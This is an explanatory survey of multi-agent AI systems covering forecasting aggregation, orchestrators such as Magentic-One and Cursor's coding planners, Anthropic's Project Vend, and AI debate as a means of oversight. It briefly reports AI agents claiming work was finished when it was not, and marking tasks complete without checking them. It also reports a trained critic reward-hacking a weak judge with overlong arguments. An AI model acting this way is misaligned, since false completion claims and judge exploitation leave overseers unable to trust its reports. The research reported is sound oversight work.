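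Agreement among the seven agents on whether a price would rise or fall gave no advantage in accuracy when Ramdowar used the majority's direction instead of the average forecast's. The average forecast had the right direction 53.2% of the time when at least six agents agreed, compared with 44.1% otherwise. But an average can have the opposite direction from the majority. If four agents predict a 1% rise and three predict a 5% fall, the average is a fall of about 1.6%. Using the majority's direction raised accuracy in the cases with less agreement to 54.3%.

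### AI forecasting in late 2026

AI forecasters have improved since the AIA Forecaster. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

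On market questions, the benchmark gives forecasters the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same new questions, so the AI systems aren't compared with an outdated human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point difference could easily be chance, though four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so pooling more forecasts doesn't help if most of the added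 ones are poor.

Some newer systems also have a model reconcile several forecasts. In Chai, Zheng and colleagues' *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), two to four agents research a question from different angles. A final agent then lists where their reports agree and conflict, and searches again if necessary. As of June 17, the system ranked first over eight weeks on FutureX, a benchmark for forecasting upcoming events. That ranking reflects the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the final searches contributed.

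Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, and asks how well this carries over to other kinds, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, no event will settle that forecast.

### Disputes that a search can settle

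A supervisor can use this method outside forecasting if the dispute depends on a fact it can look up. If two agents disagree about the date of a merger in a news summary, the supervisor can open the article. In the Disneyland dispute, it could look up flight prices, but the agents disagreed about whether someone deserves blame for an honest ultimatum, and a search on that would mostly find more opinions. Many disputes contain both kinds of disagreement, so the supervisor could settle the date of the merger while leaving open whether the summary should include it.

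The supervisor also has to find the fact that matters. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measured a related ability by asking eight models for smaller questions whose answers would change a forecast. They define the value of such a question as the expected reduction in uncertainty,

$$H(p) - \big[q\,H(p_1) + (1-q)\,H(p_0)\big],$$

where $p$ is the current forecast, $q$ is the chance that the answer is yes, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the forecasts after a yes and a no. $H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ measures uncertainty in bits. If the forecast is 50% and two equally likely answers would move it to 80% or 20%, the question is worth 0.28 bits. If they would only move it to 55% or 45%, it is worth 0.007.

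Dai and colleagues estimated these values from how far prediction market prices moved when the answers became known. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times, and the weaker models didn't clearly beat it. The models' task was harder than the supervisor's in one respect, because the answers still lay in the future. But a supervisor can make the same mistake by carefully checking a disputed detail that hardly affects the forecast.

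The method also needs a fallback for when the searches don't resolve the disagreement. The AIA Forecaster uses the average forecast, but two summaries or two verdicts about blame can't be averaged, so a designer would have to choose another rule or show the user both answers. Designers can also use past outcomes to check whether a forecasting supervisor's "high" confidence is justified, but they have no such record for a supervisor that rules on blame.

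## A central orchestrator over a team of agents

An *orchestrator* is in charge from the beginning, unlike the forecasting supervisor, which starts work only when ten agents have finished theirs. It divides up the task, tells each agent what to do, accepts or rejects the results, and decides when to stop. This lets it settle a disagreement without a debate. If two agents report different dates for a merger, for example, the orchestrator can accept one, send a third agent to check, or leave the date out, all without telling the first two that they disagreed.

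An orchestrator has more power than a judge, because it also decides what the agents investigate. Experiments on tasks with known answers suggest that it catches some of its team's mistakes. For other tasks, the evidence is mostly companies' accounts of their own systems, which describe many failures.

### How Magentic-One plans and replans

Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe a system from Microsoft in which an orchestrator directs four agents. One operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes programs and one runs them. A typical test question asks which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The system handles such a request in these steps:

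1. The orchestrator writes a *task ledger*. It lists the facts in the request, the facts to look up (the birthplaces), the facts to work out (the distances) and some educated guesses.
2. It writes a plan that assigns each step to an agent. The plan is only a guide, and nobody has to follow it exactly.
3. Before every action, it fills in a *progress ledger* by answering five questions. Is the request fully satisfied? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should go next? What should that agent do?
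4. If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, a counter goes up by one.
5. When the counter passes two, the orchestrator considers what went wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. The agents' memories are cleared, and work resumes.
6. The process ends when the orchestrator decides that the request is satisfied, or when the team reaches a limit on time or attempts. The orchestrator then gives a final answer or its best guess.

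The agents in the number game had no such rule and could trade the same proposals until time ran out. But the counter works only if the orchestrator detects that the team is stuck. The most common problem in Magentic-One's logs was agents repeating an action that had already failed, such as the same web search. The second most common was marking a task as complete without properly checking the result. (GPT-4o sorted the errors, so this ranking is approximate.) None of the five questions covers conflicts between two agents' findings, so the orchestrator also has to detect those by itself.

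Fourney and colleagues also tried a simpler orchestrator that only chose which agent went next. Performance on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools, fell by 31%. The simpler version had no ledgers, plan, loop detection or explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how much the replanning rule contributed.

The full system, built on 2024 models, answered 38% of the GAIA questions correctly, compared with 92% for people. Fourney and colleagues tested it only on tasks with checkable results, and they describe evaluating subjective and open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem.

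### Five ways to organize the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared central control with four alternatives:

- **Single agent:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and a program joins their results without comparing them.
- **Peer exchange:** the agents debate with each other and try to reach consensus.
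- **Centralized:** the agents report to an orchestrator and not to each other.
- **Hybrid:** there is an orchestrator, but the agents can also exchange some messages.

The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks. Every structure had the same tools and the same total computing budget, so the agents in a team had to split the budget that a single agent had to itself.

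The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the benchmarks and the relative change for three kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Peer exchange | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
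| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

The 80.8% gain was a rise in success from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the 70.0% loss was a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, central control lowered success by 19.2%.

The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could read regulatory news, another could read company filings, and a third could examine the effects on operations, while the orchestrator combined the findings. The Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material and crafted the item. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, even though every agent could already see the inventory, and used up its budget on messages.

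Peer exchange did better than central control in web browsing and office tasks, and lost less performance in Minecraft. Kim and colleagues suggest that peer exchange suits searches where agents can explore many possibilities in parallel. The small differences in fixing software are weak evidence, because each configuration was tested on only 20 software tasks.

### Two measures of error

Kim and colleagues use the term "error amplification" for two different quantities. The *task-level* measure compares how often a team and a single agent fail:

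$$A^{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of tasks solved. If a single agent fails on 50 of 100 tasks and a team fails on 60, the ratio is 1.2. Kim and colleagues report ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3.

The *trace-level* measure estimates how much extra work results from failures of coordination. They calculated it from the text that the agents produced along the way:

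| Structure | Trace-level amplification | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Peer exchange | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% |

By the success rates in the table, centralized teams failed about as often as a single agent, and independent agents failed 1.18 times as often. The figure of 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent already failed on more than half of the tasks.

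The two measures also rank the structures differently. Central control had the lowest trace-level amplification of any team, but peer exchange solved slightly more tasks. When Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, trace-level amplification had no significant effect on success (p = 0.66). But they had only one value of it for each structure, so its effect is hard to separate from those of the structure's other features.

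The orchestrator did reduce some kinds of error. Contradictions fell to 9.1%, from a baseline range of 12.3–18.7%, and failures to use earlier information fell to 8.3%, from a range of 15.8–25.2%. An orchestrator can find such errors by comparing its agents' reports, so it could also find them in a news summary without an answer key.

However, all six benchmarks have a test or a reference answer, so the results show that a checkpoint can catch errors, but not that an orchestrator judges well between two defensible answers. On web browsing, the orchestrator's ability even seemed to matter less than its workers'. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator beat teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator.

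### Predicting when a team will help

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict success from the language model's ability, the task and the team's structure. On configurations held back for testing, it explained 37% of the variation, or 41% with a different measure of ability. A simpler version that used only ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

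The model did better at choosing among structures, identifying the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. These configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark are much harder to predict.

They also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software and command-line work. If it holds more widely, teams will become less useful as models improve.

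Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but their statistics support it less strongly. The effect that passed both of their stricter checks was that teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well on. The term for shrinking gains from extra agents passed neither. Office tasks are also an exception, since peer exchange helped there even though a single agent already solved 63% of them.

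### An orchestrator that compares but doesn't solve

In most of these teams, the orchestrator can answer the question itself if it dislikes its workers' answers. Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, don't allow this. Their orchestrator can only take three actions, and another copy of the same model carries out each one:

- **Discover:** a worker solves the problem from scratch, using an approach that the orchestrator names.
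- **Compare:** a worker reads several candidate answers, works through the problem and writes a new answer, which may match one of the candidates.
- **Accept:** the orchestrator proposes a candidate as final, and a verifier tries to refute it. If the verifier fails, the process ends. Otherwise, the verifier's own answer becomes another candidate.

The orchestrator can call workers 20 times, and each successful objection restores all 20 calls. To prevent an endless dispute, the orchestrator can propose a final answer only five times, and the fifth is accepted without a check.

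Meng and Zhang tested the system on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. They gave the vote, the single merge and ODSA about the same amount of compute.

| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 42.7% | 45.3% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote | 44.7% | 49.3% | 65.3% |
| One worker merges separate answers | 60.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% |
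| ODSA | 60.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |

When at least one candidate was right, ODSA returned a right answer 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 53% to 69% for the majority vote. Much of this came from the comparisons, which produced about half to three-quarters of the final answers. The orchestrator may have added little. Across these questions and a set of programming problems, ODSA scored an average of 9.0 percentage points higher than a single answer, while one merge without an orchestrator scored 7.4 points higher.

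The value of the verifier is also unclear. Without it, accuracy fell by 4.0 points for GPT-OSS and 3.3 for DeepSeek, but rose by 3.3 for Gemma. Most such differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

The instructions do include a criterion that would work without a test. The orchestrator is to trust a comparison more than a verifier's objection, and either one more than the number of workers that agree. Two matching answers count as evidence only if the workers reached them independently.

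The verifier would be harder to use on a summary. Its instructions are to assume that the answer is wrong, check it against the conditions of the problem and look for a counterexample. It could refute a false date this way, but it could also object to the emphasis of every version. The process would still end at the limit of five proposals, but no verifier would have checked the final summary.

### A manager that shared its employee's weaknesses

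Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real business in which one agent managed another. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because employees persuaded it to sell at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently.

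No test can show whether a particular customer deserves a refund. The shop's profit provides a rough measure of many such decisions combined, but only later.

After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price instead of part of it. The shop began to make money, but it had also received newer models and better tools. Anthropic thinks the profit may have come in spite of Seymour.

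Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Seymour reviewed the deal and, like Claudius, was ready to go ahead. Neither agent had considered a US law from 1958 that bans such contracts. Seymour canceled the plan after an employee told them about the law.

The two agents, Claudius and Seymour, also sometimes kept chatting all night, and employees would find messages about "eternal transcendence" in the morning. Anthropic eventually fixed this with firmer instructions.

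Other changes helped more than the manager did. Anthropic made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting a customer, which led to higher but more realistic prices. It also added an agent called Clothius to make custom clothing and other merchandise, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. Anthropic thinks this worked partly because the two agents had clearly separate jobs. It made many of these changes during the same period and didn't test them separately, so the effect of each is uncertain.

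Andon Labs has since extended the idea to whole shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a lead agent runs each one, with other agents handling purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told the magazine that no human makes the decisions. Petersson has an interest in making the system look good, and a café can stay open even if many of its manager's decisions are poor.

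### Planners, workers and a judge in long coding projects

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, changed its orchestration several times while hundreds of agents tried to build a web browser. Tests can show whether a browser's code runs, but not which feature matters most or when the browser is good enough.

Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor began without an orchestrator. Agents of equal rank chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file. To prevent clashes, an agent had to lock the file before changing it, but agents often held the lock too long or didn't release it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, since none of them was responsible for the whole project.

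Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the designs that followed:

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| A planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge | The slowest worker held up the others, and the plan was too rigid |
| A lead agent that also plans, with workers but no judge | The lead agent stopped at random, did the workers' jobs and claimed to be finished too early |
| Planners that can appoint subplanners, with workers below them | The system ran for a week without human intervention |

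The judge in the first design decided after each cycle whether to run another. Cursor removed it because the agents seemed reasonably good at finishing their assigned work. The lead agent then had to plan, assign and review work, merge the results and decide whether the project was complete. Lin blames the lead agent's failures on having too many roles at once. Removing the judge may explain some of the false claims of completion, but Cursor had also removed the separate planner.

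In the final design, planners write no code. Workers don't communicate with each other, and each sends its planner a report with its results, concerns and any departures from the task. These reports help the planner change course, but they may also mislead it. Model judges tend to favor confident, well-formatted answers, and a planner reading reports could do the same.

Cursor also tried having a central agent, called the integrator, review changes and resolve conflicts before they entered the shared code. With hundreds of workers, the integrator became a bottleneck, and Cursor removed it. Cursor also required every change to be free of errors, but one small mistake could then stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. It decided to accept a small, steady number of errors instead, and recommends a final round of repairs before release.

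This compromise suits software because running the program exposes many errors. There is no similar test for an unfair verdict or a misleading summary, so later agents might build on it without noticing. Lin's reports are also an engineer's observations, with no controlled comparison of the designs.

Some of the browser's faults came from the instructions. Cursor told the agents to implement the technical standards for browsers, so they spent time on obscure features. They also neglected speed until Cursor asked for it and set time limits. And although the browser was supposed to be built from scratch, the agents used existing libraries for some parts. Cursor fixed this in a later run by listing the libraries they must not use.

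## People as judges of AI debates

An employee kept Anthropic's shop out of an illegal onion contract because they knew of a law that both agents had overlooked. A supervisor can't count on knowing more than the agents do, and Irving and colleagues designed their 2018 debate game for judges who know less than the debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested such judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Reading a debate made the judges more accurate on unfamiliar questions, but they still chose the wrong answer about four times in ten.

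### How a judge can know less than the debaters

Someone who couldn't find the right answer may still recognize which of two answers stands up to criticism. In the 2018 proposal, the debate ends when one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If it ended as soon as the judge felt ready to decide, the judge might not have heard the decisive objection.

Irving and colleagues built a website where people could try debating about photographs. Two players see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One player has to lie, and each may reveal only one pixel per game. In their example, the honest player says that one spot is the cat's green eye. The liar answers that it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green above or below that spot. The liar has to support each lie with another, until the players disagree about a single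 pixel, which the honest player reveals. In informal games, the honest player usually won.

The judge in this game only needs to follow the argument and look at one pixel. Many disputes never reach a claim that is so easy to check. Irving and colleagues also worried about *belief bias*, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, or giving more weight to people who judge well. Even if debate worked for questions about cats and dogs, they thought it reasonable to doubt that it would lead people to give up a mistaken moral view.

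### Judges who can't see the evidence

In early experiments, short debates didn't help people answer difficult questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the first clear success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges chose an answer without reading the story. The debaters could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly.

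For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, a model that argued for one answer and replied to their questions. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time. The judges didn't know whether their adviser was right.

| What the judge had | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

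People's confidence also predicted their accuracy. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgments made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. Letting the judges question the debaters didn't help. When judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked weak quotations.

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges, trained them and kept the 21 who did best on measures such as the quality of their explanations. They also point out that without the marked quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge couldn't find out.

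### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debate about COVID-19, a subject people feel more strongly about than an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics. Each person judged several factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after a session with GPT-4o. Half of the 896 sessions were debates, and in the other half a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen side.

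| Judges | Debate: before | After | Single adviser: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and skeptics by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasize that mainstream judges ended 15.2 points higher with a debate than with an adviser, but about half of that gap exists because the adviser made them worse. Among skeptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

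In 140 sessions, the adviser argued against a judge who had started with the right answer, and about half of these judges gave that answer up. Advisers that were right corrected 75% of the judges who had started out wrong. Hearing an opponent protected people from the bad advice. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser.

This was a mild test of prejudice, though. The skeptics were nearly as accurate as the other group before they heard anything, so their general views hadn't misled them much on these claims.

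### Ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues made sure that about half of their judges started with a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, black holes and supersonic aircraft. Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound, or that nobody has done this reliably.

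The person then chose between two more specific statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. One pair was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the United States paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement.

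Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, then debated the specific statements. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. In this debate, one side pointed to Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The other denied that anyone had built a reliable commercial supersonic aircraft and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judge read the exchange and answered again. Unlike the judges in the story experiment, these judges had no marked quotations, and they were instructed not to look anything up.

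The study covered 507 people in five setups, so each setup had only about a hundred. These are the results for people who judged alone:

| | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

In the debate group, 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way. That difference is larger than chance would explain (p = 0.028 after a correction for multiple tests). But final accuracy was only 57.6%, when guessing would get 50%, and with 92 people the margin of error is about ten points either way. Among the 45 who started with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong.

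The improvement also probably looks larger than it is because this group started at only 41.3%. Two other groups, of 127 and 105 people, started at 52% and 50% and read debates in the same way before a discussion. Across all three groups, reading the debates raised accuracy from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of these 324 people, 58 switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. A debate on these topics therefore probably improves accuracy by closer to 10 points than 16.

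The AI adviser raised people's confidence by 16 points but hardly changed their accuracy. It took the wrong side half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right on half of the questions. To do better, people had to tell good advice from bad, and they couldn't. An ordinary assistant is right about such facts far more than half the time, so this result doesn't show that AI advice is useless.

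After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different statement on the same topic. The participants' accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original statement before the debate. The researchers take this as a sign that what people learn carries over to related questions, but the difference could be chance.

### Votes and discussions among judges

Both of the remedies that Irving and colleagues suggested for belief bias appear in this study. To test them, Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate on their own and sorted them into 72 groups of three. These people never met. The researchers counted their answers in two ways, by simple majority and by *confidence-weighted voting*, in which each answer $v$ receives the total confidence of the judges who chose it:

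$$W(v) = \sum_{i:\, v_i = v} c_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is judge $i$'s answer and $c_i$ is that judge's confidence. In a group of three, one judge can overrule the other two only if that judge's confidence exceeds the sum of theirs. For example, if two judges choose the first statement with confidences of 30 and 35, and the third chooses the other statement with 90, the third judge's answer wins by 90 to 65.

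| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Weighted voting gave the best result for people in the study, with 47 of 72 groups right. The plain majority got 45 right, so the experiment can't show that the weights help. Condorcet's argument would predict most of weighted voting's advantage over individuals. If three judges are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 63% of the time.

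Weighting votes by confidence may help, because confident people were right more often. Accuracy was about 61% over all judgments and 74% among those with a confidence of at least 75. Confidence was a weaker signal here than in the story experiment, where accuracy at the same threshold was 94%. A weighted vote also often fails when most of a group's members share a false belief. In the 36 groups with such a majority, it was right only 44% of the time after the debate.

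Discussing a debate with other people did not make judges more accurate. In one setup, 127 people read a debate and answered, then chatted online in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after it, a difference of one person, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another setup, each person talked with two language models that took opposite sides. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, and confidence also rose.

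A group that wants several people's judgment can therefore count their answers without holding a discussion. But the evidence comes from short text chats between strangers, and colleagues with different expertise might have more to tell each other.

### The same debates before model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight language models. Most of the models had already learned the facts, so the researchers ran a second version in which they assigned each judge a true or a false general belief in its instructions. Scores in that version start near 50% because half of the judges received a false belief.

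| Judge | Own beliefs: before | After | Assigned beliefs: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 53.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 63.1% | 43.8% |
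| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 44.2% | 39.8% |

Five of these 16 changes are too large to explain by chance. GPT-5.2 improved with its own beliefs, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with assigned ones. Gemma got worse with its own beliefs, and Qwen got worse with assigned ones. The paper's title, which says that weaker models don't correct their judgments through debate, is therefore too sweeping.

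The three small models at the bottom of the table were very sensitive to the order of the arguments. With its own beliefs, Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. Claude showed no such effect. Most of the small models' losses came from debates in which the false side went first.

People gained more from the debates than most models did, but they were still far less accurate. On these questions, any of the five commercial models would have been a better arbiter than a person, even without reading the debate. The 2018 proposal concerns questions whose answers the judge doesn't know, so this result doesn't count against it. But it means the experiment compares people who could learn something from a debate with models that mostly couldn't.

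The assigned beliefs are an imperfect way around this problem. Each judge was instructed to answer from a given point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong reasons to. A model that kept a false answer may have been unconvinced by the debate, or it may have been following the instruction to answer from its assigned view.

### Panels of models

The model judges also held discussions in panels of three or seven. Most judges held the true belief in about half the panels and the false one in the rest. A uniform panel consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. For a mixed panel, Carro and colleagues drew each judge at random from the five commercial models and gave it a character, with details such as religion and political party.

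| Panel | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies, consensus required | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three copies | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three mixed judges | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed judges | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The first row counts the decisions of whole panels, and the others count individual judges. Only the changes in the first and last rows are statistically reliable.

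Forcing the panels to agree lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9% where the majority had started with the true belief, while accuracy stayed at about 8% in panels with a false majority. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the 4.1% of panels that never reached agreement counted as wrong.

Conformity explains much of what happened in the uniform panels. In panels of three, judges who were outnumbered after the debate changed their answer in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. This helps when the majority is right and hurts when it is wrong. (Among the seven models that judged computer programs, the majority was usually right, so conformity did little harm there.)

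Outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, so conformity can't be the whole explanation. In the uniform panels of three, judges with the true belief gave up a right answer in 25.8% of cases, while judges with the false belief gave up a wrong one in 17.7%. In panels of seven, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. Confidence doesn't explain this gap. Outnumbered judges who switched had been slightly less confident than those who held out (77.8 compared with 80.8), but outnumbered judges with the true belief were more confident on average than those with the false one (81.5 compared with 78.7).

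Carro and colleagues suggest that the false position may have been more persuasive, or that the judges with the false belief may have held on to it harder, even though both kinds of judge received the same form of instruction. Claude's response to the debates supports the second explanation. When it judged alone with a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, so a good argument from the other side made it no more willing to change its answer. The difference between the two kinds of judge is also uncertain, because it wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

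The pattern reversed in mixed panels. In panels of seven, outnumbered judges gave up right answers in 11.1% of cases and wrong ones in 27.8%. This may be because different models notice different flaws in an argument. But some of the other models were also easier to correct than Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging alone with a false belief, went from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate. A mixed panel may do better just because it contains a few judges that are easier to correct. The characters could also have contributed, since the uniform panels had none.

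Larger panels weren't reliably more accurate. Weighting votes by confidence wouldn't be a safe remedy for judges like these, because a judge's confidence depended mainly on whether its answer fitted the belief it had been given. Judges given a false belief were less confident when they were right.

### Whether lies are harder to defend

Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. In that case, a debater should win more often when it has the right answer. Khan and colleagues measured this with ratings like those of chess players. Each debater got one rating for arguing the right answer, $E^C$, and another for arguing the wrong one, $E^I$. When two copies of a debater face each other, the ratings predict that the copy with the right answer wins with probability

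$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E^C - E^I)/400}}.$$

If the ratings for the right and wrong answers are equal, the right answer has a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point advantage raises that chance to 64%, and a 200-point advantage raises it to 76%. The right answer had the higher rating, and its advantage was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall.

With a single adviser, model judges became less accurate as Khan and colleagues made the advisers more persuasive, because the advisers improved most at defending wrong answers. Greater persuasiveness improved accuracy only when an equally skilled opponent could reply.

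Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that being right did little to make a single AI adviser more persuasive unless people got feedback on their answers. People answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. When nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. The model that was always right was more persuasive only among people who were already very confident of their first answer. When people did get feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time.

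In the debates of Carro and colleagues, the true side convinced 58.6% of the 324 people who judged the statement under debate. This advantage was much smaller than in the story experiment, possibly because people had no quotations to check. For example, if a debater denied that a reliable supersonic airliner had ever existed, only a reader who already knew about Concorde could tell that the claim was false.

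The advantage may also disappear when debaters train to win, as the 2018 proposal requires. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve math problems and criticize solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The critic earned its reward by convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. In early runs it learned to write very long arguments, which the judge favored, and soon won almost every debate, even when the solution was right.

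Limiting each critique to 150 words fixed this. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6%. Kenton and colleagues think a trained debater will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. The debates that Khan's and Carro's teams showed to people also had word limits, but none of those debaters had trained against human judges, so nobody knows which human weaknesses they would learn to exploit if they did.

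The debaters also have to know more than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped model judges only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In all the experiments with people, the researchers also told one debater to defend the wrong answer. Under the 2018 rules, both agents may argue for the same answer, and an agent would lie only if it expected to win by lying. The experiments measure how well people resist a lie, but not how often agents would tell one.

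### Questions without a known answer

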